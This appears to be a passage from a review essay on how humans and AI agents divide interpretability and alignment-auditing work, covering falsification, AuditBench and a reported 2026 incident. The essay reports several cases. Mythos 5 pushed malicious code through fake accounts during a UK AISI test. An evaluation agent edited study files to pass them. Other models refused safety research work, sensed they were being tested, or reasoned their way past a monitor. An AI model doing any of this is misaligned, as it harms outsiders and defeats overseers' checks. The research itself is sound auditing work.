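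### Generating and selecting

None of these studies compares human and AI hypotheses about the inner workings of the same network. The closest evidence suggests that generating ideas and selecting among them should be divided differently between humans and AI. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that in a 2024 study at Stanford, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's proposals were competitive with those of human researchers, but its evaluations of proposals were less convincing.

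When experiments are easy to run, researchers don't need good taste in hypotheses because they can select them by testing. Suppose an agent writes 50 hypotheses about an attention head and only one is true. If a test passes true hypotheses 90 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent of the time, about six will pass, and each of those has a 16 percent chance of being true. A hypothesis that also passes a second independent test of the same quality has a 62 percent chance, and one that passes a third has a 94 percent chance. This takes about 57 tests in total. Experiments like HyVE's are so easy to run that a person who insisted on writing the hypotheses would save almost no work and might leave out the true one. It would be more useful for that person to make sure the three tests are independent, for example by using different methods and different sentences.

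Not every hypothesis can be tested when each test means retraining a large model or spending months on a new method. A poor choice then uses up resources that a better hypothesis needed, so the choice is worth leaving to people. The researchers in *TASTE* were much more reliable when they had discussed the proposals and felt sure of their answer, so a single supervisor skimming an agent's list would probably lose most of the human advantage. An agent can still write the list, and researchers can add their own ideas.

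## Agents that look for errors and counterexamples in human claims

A researcher can also write a hypothesis and have an agent try to disprove it. If the researcher claims that head 9.9 copies names, the agent looks for sentences where the head doesn't. The researcher needs very little trust in the agent to accept a counterexample it finds, but much more to rely on its report that it found none.

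### Why a counterexample is easy to trust

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write a claim as *H*(*x*) ⇒ *P*(*x*), meaning that every input *x* that meets conditions *H* has property *P*. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions but lacks the property. Anyone who has that input can check both points, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, an AI or a random number generator produced it.

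The Jacobian conjecture is a 1939 claim about which polynomial functions other polynomials can undo. In 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Fable 5, an Anthropic model, found a 216-character counterexample to it, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Although the counterexample was hard to find, it was quick to check, as Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* points out, and several mathematicians did so independently.

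A counterexample has to meet the conditions of the original claim. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026), a collection of AI-found disproofs, mentions a claimed disproof of another conjecture that reportedly fails because the AI used, without saying so, a kind of object that the conjecture excludes. Something similar can happen with circuits. The agent of Haklay and colleagues found that head 9.9 didn't work for a company and its client, but Wang and colleagues had only made claims about people's names, so the agent had found a limit to the claim rather than an error in it.

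Most interpretability claims allow exceptions, unlike a mathematical conjecture. One failing sentence would refute "head 9.9 copies every name it attends to", but Wang and colleagues reported a success rate above 95 percent. If an agent searched 10,000 sentences and found 20 failures, its result would be consistent with that rate. To refute a rate, the agent needs a fair sample, and readers need to be able to see how it chose the sample.

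### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and an agent finds a flaw in a false claim with probability *s*. If the agent finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *s*)) = 1 / (2 − *s*).

With *s* = 0.9, this is 0.91. With *s* = 0.09, it is 0.52, and the search was hardly worth running.

The lower figure comes from a test in which Sinha and colleagues gave models 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked for an input on which each program failed. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, succeeded on about 9 percent of them, although its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems. Today's models are far stronger, but the result still shows that skill at solving problems is a poor guide to *s*, so researchers have to measure *s* separately.

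Giving a model more attempts may not turn up many more counterexamples. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples that a computer can verify. The model solved 49.8 percent of test problems in one attempt and 54.1 percent in nine. If every attempt had an independent chance of about one half, nine attempts would have solved nearly all of them. The model evidently failed mostly on the same problems each time, so nine failed searches by one model give little more evidence that a claim is true than one failed search does.

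Results in mathematics also give a rough idea of what current models can do. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), GPT models worked on 200 conjectures from recent papers and proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Language models reviewed these and accepted 84 percent. These figures don't apply to claims about circuits. To measure *s* for such claims, researchers could give agents a mix of true and false descriptions of networks compiled from known programs and count how many of the false ones the agents refute.

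### Claims that hold on only one kind of text

A good place for an agent to start looking for counterexamples is text that the researcher didn't use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

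Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons, with each set drawn from one of four collections of text. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of these sets, compared with 14 percent of sets of random sentences, so the patterns were real. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections, and random directions in BERT's activity showed patterns just as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how narrow each collection is. Similar sentences produce similar activity in BERT, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

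Someone who saw only the Quora questions would have formed a sensible hypothesis about songs, and more Quora questions would have kept confirming it. An agent can refute a hypothesis like this simply by running the neuron on other text, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a related weakness, in that replacing a word with a synonym can change which features are most active. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In one example, features about cultivating a pathogen gave way to features about workplace culture. The average overlap score was 0.37 for an SAE on GPT-2, meaning roughly 11 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.78 for one on Gemma 2 2B, or about 17 or 18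 features.

Some of these changes may not count against the features, because GPT-2 itself changed its next-word prediction after 21 percent of the single-word swaps, and the features may have correctly reflected that. Ladner and Althoff also point out that such an attack shows only the worst result among the inputs it tried. To rule out anything worse, they used formal verification, which calculates a bound that covers every input in a defined set. For one layer of GPT-2, even after retraining the SAE, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 features. An agent that searched for synonyms and found no problem would not have provided such a guarantee.

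### The previous-token head in Pythia-160M

One published label came into doubt almost by accident. Haklay and colleagues' comparison of agents with published explanations included the indirect-object circuit of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Tigges and colleagues (2024) had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. It is the only such head in their circuit, and later heads are supposed to use its output to recognise the repeated name.

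The agent was trying to explain the head and had not been told to challenge this label. Its experiments didn't consistently show the expected pattern. The researchers then tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in 42 percent of them.

With 150 examples, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 50 percent, so the head probably doesn't attend mainly to the previous token in ordinary text. But 42 percent is a strong tendency if the head can attend to dozens of earlier tokens. Tigges and colleagues studied the head on indirect-object sentences, where it may behave more regularly than it does on the Pile. The result is good evidence against the label as a general description, but weaker evidence against the head's role in the circuit. The count is easy to repeat, so readers can check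 it without trusting the agent.

A second disagreement was less clear. In the box-tracking circuit, 40 heads are labeled "value fetcher" because they supposedly retrieve the object in the box that the question is about. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples and found that some didn't fit the label. For example, replacing the activity of a head that retrieves the right object shouldn't make the model *more* likely to name that object. They highlighted the ten worst heads on each test, but ten heads would rank worst even if every label were correct, so this doesn't show how many labels are wrong.

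### Backup heads in an addition circuit

An agent can also wrongly reject a true claim if it uses the wrong test. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that completes sums of the form *A* + *B* + *C* =. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025) had found a small set of components that was enough to do the sums, but had not said what each one does. Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles by experiment. They deliberately kept four that looked important but the model could do without.

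One of these was the MLP in layer 29. The logit lens put the correct answer among its top five predictions for 39 percent of the sums, yet switching it off left the model's accuracy at 100 percent. Three people rated HyVE's descriptions of the ten components:

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

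Gemini often assumed that a component affected the answer because the logit lens showed the answer at that component. It had written some of the best descriptions for the small compiled networks, so success on those networks was a poor predictor of success on an ordinary model.

Head 16.1 shows how a true claim can fail a test. HyVE, running on Claude, first guessed that this head was a main route carrying the number *C* to the end of the sentence. Knocking out the head didn't lower accuracy, so HyVE rejected the guess. It then proposed that 16.1 was a backup that mattered only when heads 15.3 and 15.31 were missing, and a second experiment supported this. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, accuracy fell from 100 percent to 74.7 percent without head 15.3, to 41.4 percent without 15.3 and 15.31, and to 12.1 percent without all three heads.

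Suppose a researcher had claimed only that head 16.1 carries information about *C*. An agent that knocked out this head and ran no further tests would have wrongly reported a refutation. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small would cause the same mistake.

In this case, HyVE supplied roles that the original analysis had left out, but it didn't correct anyone, and Khan and colleagues already knew the answers. They suggest running such agents on published circuits to look for mechanisms that people missed. The work on head 16.1 makes that look feasible, at least with the better models.

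### Checking a study by running its code

Human claims can also fail because the research behind them doesn't support them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, which checks interpretability studies by running their code. They tried it on 30 research outputs: ten published projects by people, ten attempts by an agent to replicate known results, and ten investigations by an agent of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

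The system works through a pass-or-fail checklist. It compares the conclusions with the recorded results, tries to reproduce those results without seeing the report, and tests whether the findings extend to other models or data. Three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, with one person reviewing each output.

The human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and it agreed with the reviewers on more than 80 percent of the checks. Agreement fell to about 45 percent for versions that couldn't see the code or couldn't run it, which is slightly worse than random guessing on pass-or-fail questions. These versions tended to mark too many items as failures. An agent that only reads papers is therefore a poor substitute for one that runs the experiments.

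The 51 extra failures aren't quite enough to show that the system reviews better than people do. It ran three times on each output, and a failure in any run counted, while each person reviewed an output once. Some of the extra failures also arose because the system and the reviewers interpreted the checklist differently. For example, the system objected to repeated blocks of code that the reviewers accepted. The reviewers rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had also helped to build it. The evidence that the system is faster is stronger. People took 2.2 hours per output on average, while the system usually took less than half an hour on the agents' work and about an hour on human projects.

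Some of the failures were serious. In a replication of the indirect-object study, an agent reported strong support for the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2 percent of the original performance. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, but knocking it out had only 0.73 times the effect of knocking out random components. The human reviewer had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

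Agents carried out both of those studies. Bai and colleagues give milder examples from human projects. One project lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, and another contained a notebook file that wouldn't open. Missing code gives readers less reason to believe a result, but it doesn't make the result false. Their study is good evidence that an agent can find gaps in human research, but much weaker evidence that it can show human claims are wrong.

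People alone found the other 20 failures. In one, an agent had reported a neuron's support as +0.13 across several tasks, but the figure came only from the translation task. Bai and colleagues say these 20 involved judgements about interpretation and scope.

The overlap between the two sets gives a rough estimate of how many failures both the people and the system missed. If all the failures were genuine, and the people and the system found them independently, the total would be about 87 × 118 / 67, or 153. Together they found 138, so they missed about 15. The real number could well be higher, because both used the same checklist and would tend to overlook whatever it left out. Bai and colleagues noticed that the system could find more problems when it worked without the checklist.

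The system also needs checking. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's files to justify passing the study, until the researchers restricted its access and gave it stricter instructions. Tan, one of its designers, said in his 2025 talk that the team didn't know how to evaluate it. They could start by planting errors in sound studies and counting how many the system finds.

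## Audits that ask AI to infer a model's hidden aims

An agent that audits a model usually starts with only the model, whereas one that looks for counterexamples starts with a claim to attack. The auditor has to work out whether the model has a hidden behaviour or aim, and what that might be. Researchers measure how well auditors do this by training a model to have a behaviour and conceal it, then counting how often the auditors find it.

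### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a kind of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the designers didn't intend. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The same people can't repeat the audit to narrow that range because they now know the answer, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues point out in *AuditBench* (2026).

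Agents can repeat the game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one successful run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further checks confirmed this.

A single agent solved the game 13 percent of the time. It often stuck with an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent. If single runs were independent, at least one of four would be correct 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), and at least one of ten would be correct 75 percent of the time. So part of the difficulty was probably recognising the right answer among the wrong ones.

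The human teams did better, but the difference is a poor estimate of the loss of trust. There were only four teams, each with several people. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game used to test it, which may have inflated its results, and 2025 models were much weaker than today's.

Anthropic built two other agents with narrower jobs. One received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88 percent of runs, the test distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The other held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, though it isn't surprising that the highest one came from the agent that was told what to look for.

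A person and an agent can also audit a model together. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Coin tosses would give that result about 3 percent of the time, so it was probably not luck. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the test doesn't show how much of the work the agent did.

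### AuditBench

One hidden objective is too few to show which tools help an auditor, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models. They trained each from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play an assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

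Each behaviour has four versions. The researchers implanted it with either sample conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess to the behaviour by showing it answers that did not reveal it. For two of the versions, they also penalised answers that did.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of the ten was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. Some of the results were:

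| Tool given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the answer's first words, with inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

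All of these are black-box tools except steering, which changes the model's internal activity. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant, and may reveal things it has learned not to say in a chat. The helper model writes many openings, runs them all, and gives the investigator the results. Without a helper, the three sampling tools did no better than ordinary chat.

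The success of text completion depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The method found the behaviour in 86.6 percent of runs on document-trained models in the easier group and 82.6 percent in the group that had also been penalised for confessing. Its overall average was 58 percent, which implies an average of about 31 percent on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may produce something similar when it continues raw text, but a model with a natural flaw would probably not have been trained on such documents.

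White-box tools helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the document-trained models in the easier group, but made almost no difference on the conversation-trained ones. On models that had been penalised for confessing, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. The hardest models were the conversation-trained ones that had received this penalty. The agent found their behaviours in 22.2 percent of runs on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

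These rates also overstate how reliable an audit's conclusions would be, because the agent gets ten guesses. If the ten guesses are all different and one of them is right in 58 percent of runs, a guess picked at random from the list is right less than 6 percent of the time. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks of Llama that the researchers hadn't removed. Every model in the benchmark has an implanted behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

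### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether each tool's output contained useful clues to the hidden behaviour, because running the agent each time would have been too slow. Some tools that did well on these checks didn't help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One problem is that agents use good tools too little or use them badly. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion, it never tried the tool. When it could choose the first words of the model's answer, it often picked words the model would probably have said anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper model fixed much of this by supplying varied inputs automatically.

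A noisy tool also distracts the agent. Agents that read summaries from Petri questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which were often irrelevant. Steering towards honesty was worse, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated these false confessions. On the easier document-trained models, Petri lowered the agent's score by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

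Petri did help with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri, the agent discovered that a model deferred to users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs without it. But the agent noticed a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without.

The third reason is that the agent can have the right evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. An SAE showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and code but never gave it an impossible problem. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

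Despite this weakness, agents had proposed reasonable hypotheses about the small compiled circuits in HyVE's benchmark, where the problem was narrower. HyVE was given a specific component to explain and examples of the network's task, while an auditor has to consider every way a model could misbehave, without a short list of possibilities.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better. It's also unclear how much of the gap is specific to AI. Nobody gave human auditors the same list of programming features, and some of them might have missed the hardcoded answers too. Comparing human auditors with the agent would be easy and would measure the loss of trust much more directly than comparing one tool with another.

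### Better ways to read the model's activity

Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activity in plain English, so they might help an agent more than a list of features would. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent an oracle of the kind developed by Karvonen and colleagues (2026). It made a large difference in one case, a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle, compared with one run with chat alone and eight with an SAE. With two of the black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs each.

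Across all 14 behaviours, though, the oracle did not clearly help. The agent did better with it than without it on eight, and we would expect seven if it made no difference. The oracle was still one of the two best white-box tools.

A newer tool has had more success. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation *h* into a written description, and the second rebuilds *h* from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding *h* accurately, so a description that leaves out important information earns less. Agents with this tool beat the baselines in an audit of a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to that model's training data.

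The result shows that the failures in AuditBench don't apply to every white-box tool. But it comes from a different benchmark, so it doesn't show that agents would do better with this tool than with the best text completion. The training also doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a false sentence could remain if it helps the second copy rebuild the activity or doesn't interfere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check their findings about Claude Opus 4.6, including the finding that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

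### From a mechanism to a goal

AuditBench examines what a model does. People deciding whether to trust a model also want to know its aims, because they hope these will predict its behaviour in untested situations. Most of the arguments against leaving this judgement to AI are good reasons to doubt any auditor's conclusion, so they are weaker as reasons to prefer a human's.

#### Several goals can explain the same evidence

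Take the version of PRISM-4 that favours Russia. Suppose an auditor finds a feature that responds to Russian foreign policy, and steering with it makes the model's answers more favourable to Russia. The model might be trying to advance Russian interests. It might be agreeing with users it takes to be sympathetic. Or it might be playing the part of PRISM-4, a character that its training documents described as having this preference. The evidence changes the odds of loyalty against role-play by the ratio

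P(evidence | loyalty) / P(evidence | role-play).

If both explanations predict the evidence equally well, the ratio is 1 and the auditor has learned nothing about which is right.

When several explanations fit a model's behavior, an auditor can often find a situation where they predict different things. For example, removing the name PRISM-4 from the model's instructions should weaken the behavior more if the model is performing than if it is loyal. An agent can run that experiment as easily as a person can. Neither human nor AI auditors can easily test for goals that would lead to different actions only in situations that are dangerous or hard to stage, such as when the model has real power over people.

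#### Nobody agrees what a goal looks like inside a network

Researchers can test the claim that head 9.9 copies names because they agree on what copying would look like, but they have no comparable test for a goal. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in 2026, that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". Activity related to rule-breaking would be good evidence that the network represents the idea of breaking a rule. It would be weaker evidence that the model knows it is breaking one, and even weaker evidence of why it does so.

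It may be unclear whose goal the auditor is looking for. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant could have a goal that the network simulating it does not have.

The best reply is that auditors don't need the word "goal." Anyone can test the claim that "the model will continue an attack after learning that the victim is real," and it covers most of what someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know. But auditors can't use such claims to predict what the model will do in untested situations unless something connects the claims, which the idea of a goal was supposed to do.

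#### Real models have no answer key

In a real audit, nobody can look up whether the conclusion was right. AuditBench does provide answers, but they establish less than they seem to. The benchmark describes one model as secretly *wanting* users to become attached to it. The researchers trained that model on text and measured how often it behaved that way, which doesn't establish whether it wants anything.

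Scientists usually can't look up the right answer, so they test their ideas by making predictions. An auditor who thinks a model has a particular aim can likewise write down how the model should behave in new situations that someone else chooses. Researchers can also implant behaviours in models and measure how often an auditor identifies them correctly before trusting it with a real model.

#### Implanted behaviours may be unlike natural ones

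Measuring auditors this way works only if the test models resemble real ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that many don't. They examined 80 published models that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. Training had taught these models to answer only "yes" or "no", so when an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. This limit on its answers, rather than concealment, made the rule harder to find.

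The researchers retrained all 80 models with a gentler method. The logit lens became better at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation of 0.76). So tests on damaged models can make a tool look worse than it is.

Implanted behaviours can also make auditing look more effective than it would be on real models. In one set of document-trained models, roughly a quarter of the words that researchers decoded from the change in internal activity were related to the implanted behaviour, even when the models were processing ordinary web text. Few natural flaws would leave such an obvious trace. AuditBench's results ranged from 22.2 to 51.3 percent depending on how researchers had trained the models, so nobody knows which figure applies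 to a model whose flaws were not implanted.

One remedy is to blend the trained model with the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*ₜ,

where *W*₀ is the original model's weights, *W*ₜ is the weights after training, and *q* is between 0 and 1. A lower *q* keeps more of the original model's abilities but weakens the implanted behaviour. This makes the tests more realistic, although someone still chose the behaviour in advance. The same doubt applies to results for human auditors, since the teams in Anthropic's game also worked on a model with an implanted objective.

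#### An AI auditor may resemble the model it audits

An AI auditor built from the model it is auditing, or trained in a similar way, may find the same bad arguments convincing. It might also share the model's hidden aim and protect it. A human auditor can be fooled or have a commercial interest in the result, but is unlikely to have picked up the aim from the same training.

There is little evidence so far that AI auditors protect other models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Two models often refused to do the work, though a refusal is easy to see. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests of whether models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude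 wrote it. Haiku 4.5 did, but the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

These tests would miss an auditor that shared the audited model's aim and concealed it well. They also measure only favouritism, so they would miss an impartial auditor that makes the same mistakes as the model. Using auditors from several developers would reduce the risk of shared mistakes but not remove it, since developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways. People can guard against both problems by reading some of the original evidence, at least where they can understand it.

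### The July 2026 incident

Investigations of a real incident show how such audits work when nobody has implanted the behaviour. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July.

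Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to hide malicious code in software that other people install, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. The developer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

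The transcripts showed what Mythos 5 had done, but not why. The model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was still unsure when the agent had realized its actions were real.

#### Changing what the model knew

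To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the point just before the attack. When a task becomes too long to fit in a model's context window, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary, first replacing misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They either let the model continue from each version in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

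With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking, including in all 25 samples with 16 additions. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

This experiment is strong evidence against the simplest innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked the information to tell that the developer was real. The model had that information and could draw the right conclusion when asked. The drop from 25 attacks to three shows that a direct instruction changed its behaviour much more than learning that it would hurt someone. This fits a model that is trying to complete its task and gives little weight to harm, not one that aims to cause harm for its own sake.

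Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

#### The case for motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 arguments that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when a model explained whether it thought the developer was real. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the presence of CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign that the developer was a planted character, even though many human programmers use such assistants. In 12 percent, it cited the date being in 2026, which was the actual year.

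The researchers concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching conclusions that allow it to carry on. They gave two reasons. First, Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. Second, every invalid argument supported the view that the developer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

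The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems. The developer was real, so arguments for that conclusion were likely to be sound, and most invalid arguments would be on the other side whatever the model's motive. A model trained on thousands of simulations might also assume that everything is a simulation, and make the same errors without any motive. Researchers could test this by giving the model a task that it can complete only if the other person is real, and checking whether the errors change direction.

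The gap between what Mythos 5 said and what it did is better evidence, because if it honestly believed everything was simulated, its answers should reflect that as well as its actions. But a gap is not quite the same as motivated reasoning. In many of the attacks, the models never mentioned possible harm, and a model that doesn't consider harm doesn't need a bad argument to excuse it.

The researchers thought the model's motivation was "likely towards completing assigned tasks, rather than other forms of motivation", but added that this is difficult to analyse. They suggested that training may have favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, though they said they knew little about how Anthropic trained the model. Their evidence was the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions. The last two come from the model under investigation, and nobody has a reliable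 way to verify them.

Anthropic called the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Whether that is right depends partly on what the model believed. Creating fake accounts to deceive a person is plainly dishonest, but it may not be if the model believed the person was a character in an exercise.

#### Who did the work

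AI did much of the work in UK AISI's investigation, but people made the main judgements:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Noticing the incident | UK AISI's security team |
| Choosing the questions and designing the edits | Researchers |
| Simulating the environment in the follow-up tests | Claude Opus 5 |
| Classifying the models' answers and actions | Claude Opus 5 |
| Deciding which justifications were invalid | Researchers |
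| Drawing the conclusion about motive | Researchers |

Opus 5, an Anthropic model, was also one of the models under test, and it had given invalid reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. That makes it a questionable judge of whether an argument is sound. However, the researchers decided which arguments were invalid and asked Opus 5 only to recognise them, which is an easier task. Recognition errors are also easy to find, because anyone with the transcripts can check a sample.

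An automated reader with more freedom could have made a worse mistake. Anthropic had separately investigated similar incidents in its own tests, including one involving Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in that incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem justified. This is the best evidence so far for the worry about shared blind spots, although a tired human reader might have accepted the same reasoning.

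AI was also useful for searching, within limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an agent that searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth, which Anthropic came across while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged, and found nothing else as serious. No team of people could have read that many transcripts. But if Claude accepts the same excuses as the model that wrote a transcript, some incidents could have passed both stages.

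#### Why the newer models behaved better

UK AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, but the newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models could have left outsiders alone because they cared about them or because they wanted to pass the test.

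Järviniemi and colleagues said they couldn't tell which explanation was right. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Both had access to the transcripts, experienced researchers and capable AI.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but the two groups shared and discussed their findings as they worked. Their agreement that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had not conferred. UK AISI is giving the transcripts to METR for a separate review. To distinguish between the two explanations for the newer models' behaviour, METR or anyone else would need a test that those models don't recognise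 as a test.

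## How laboratories divided the work from 2024 to 2026

UK AISI clearly recorded which steps of its investigation people did and which Claude did. Few interpretability papers include such a record, because they are written to explain a network, not how the researchers worked. Readers can still reconstruct much of the division of labour from the papers and blog posts of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability.

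### Machine labels and human case studies at Anthropic

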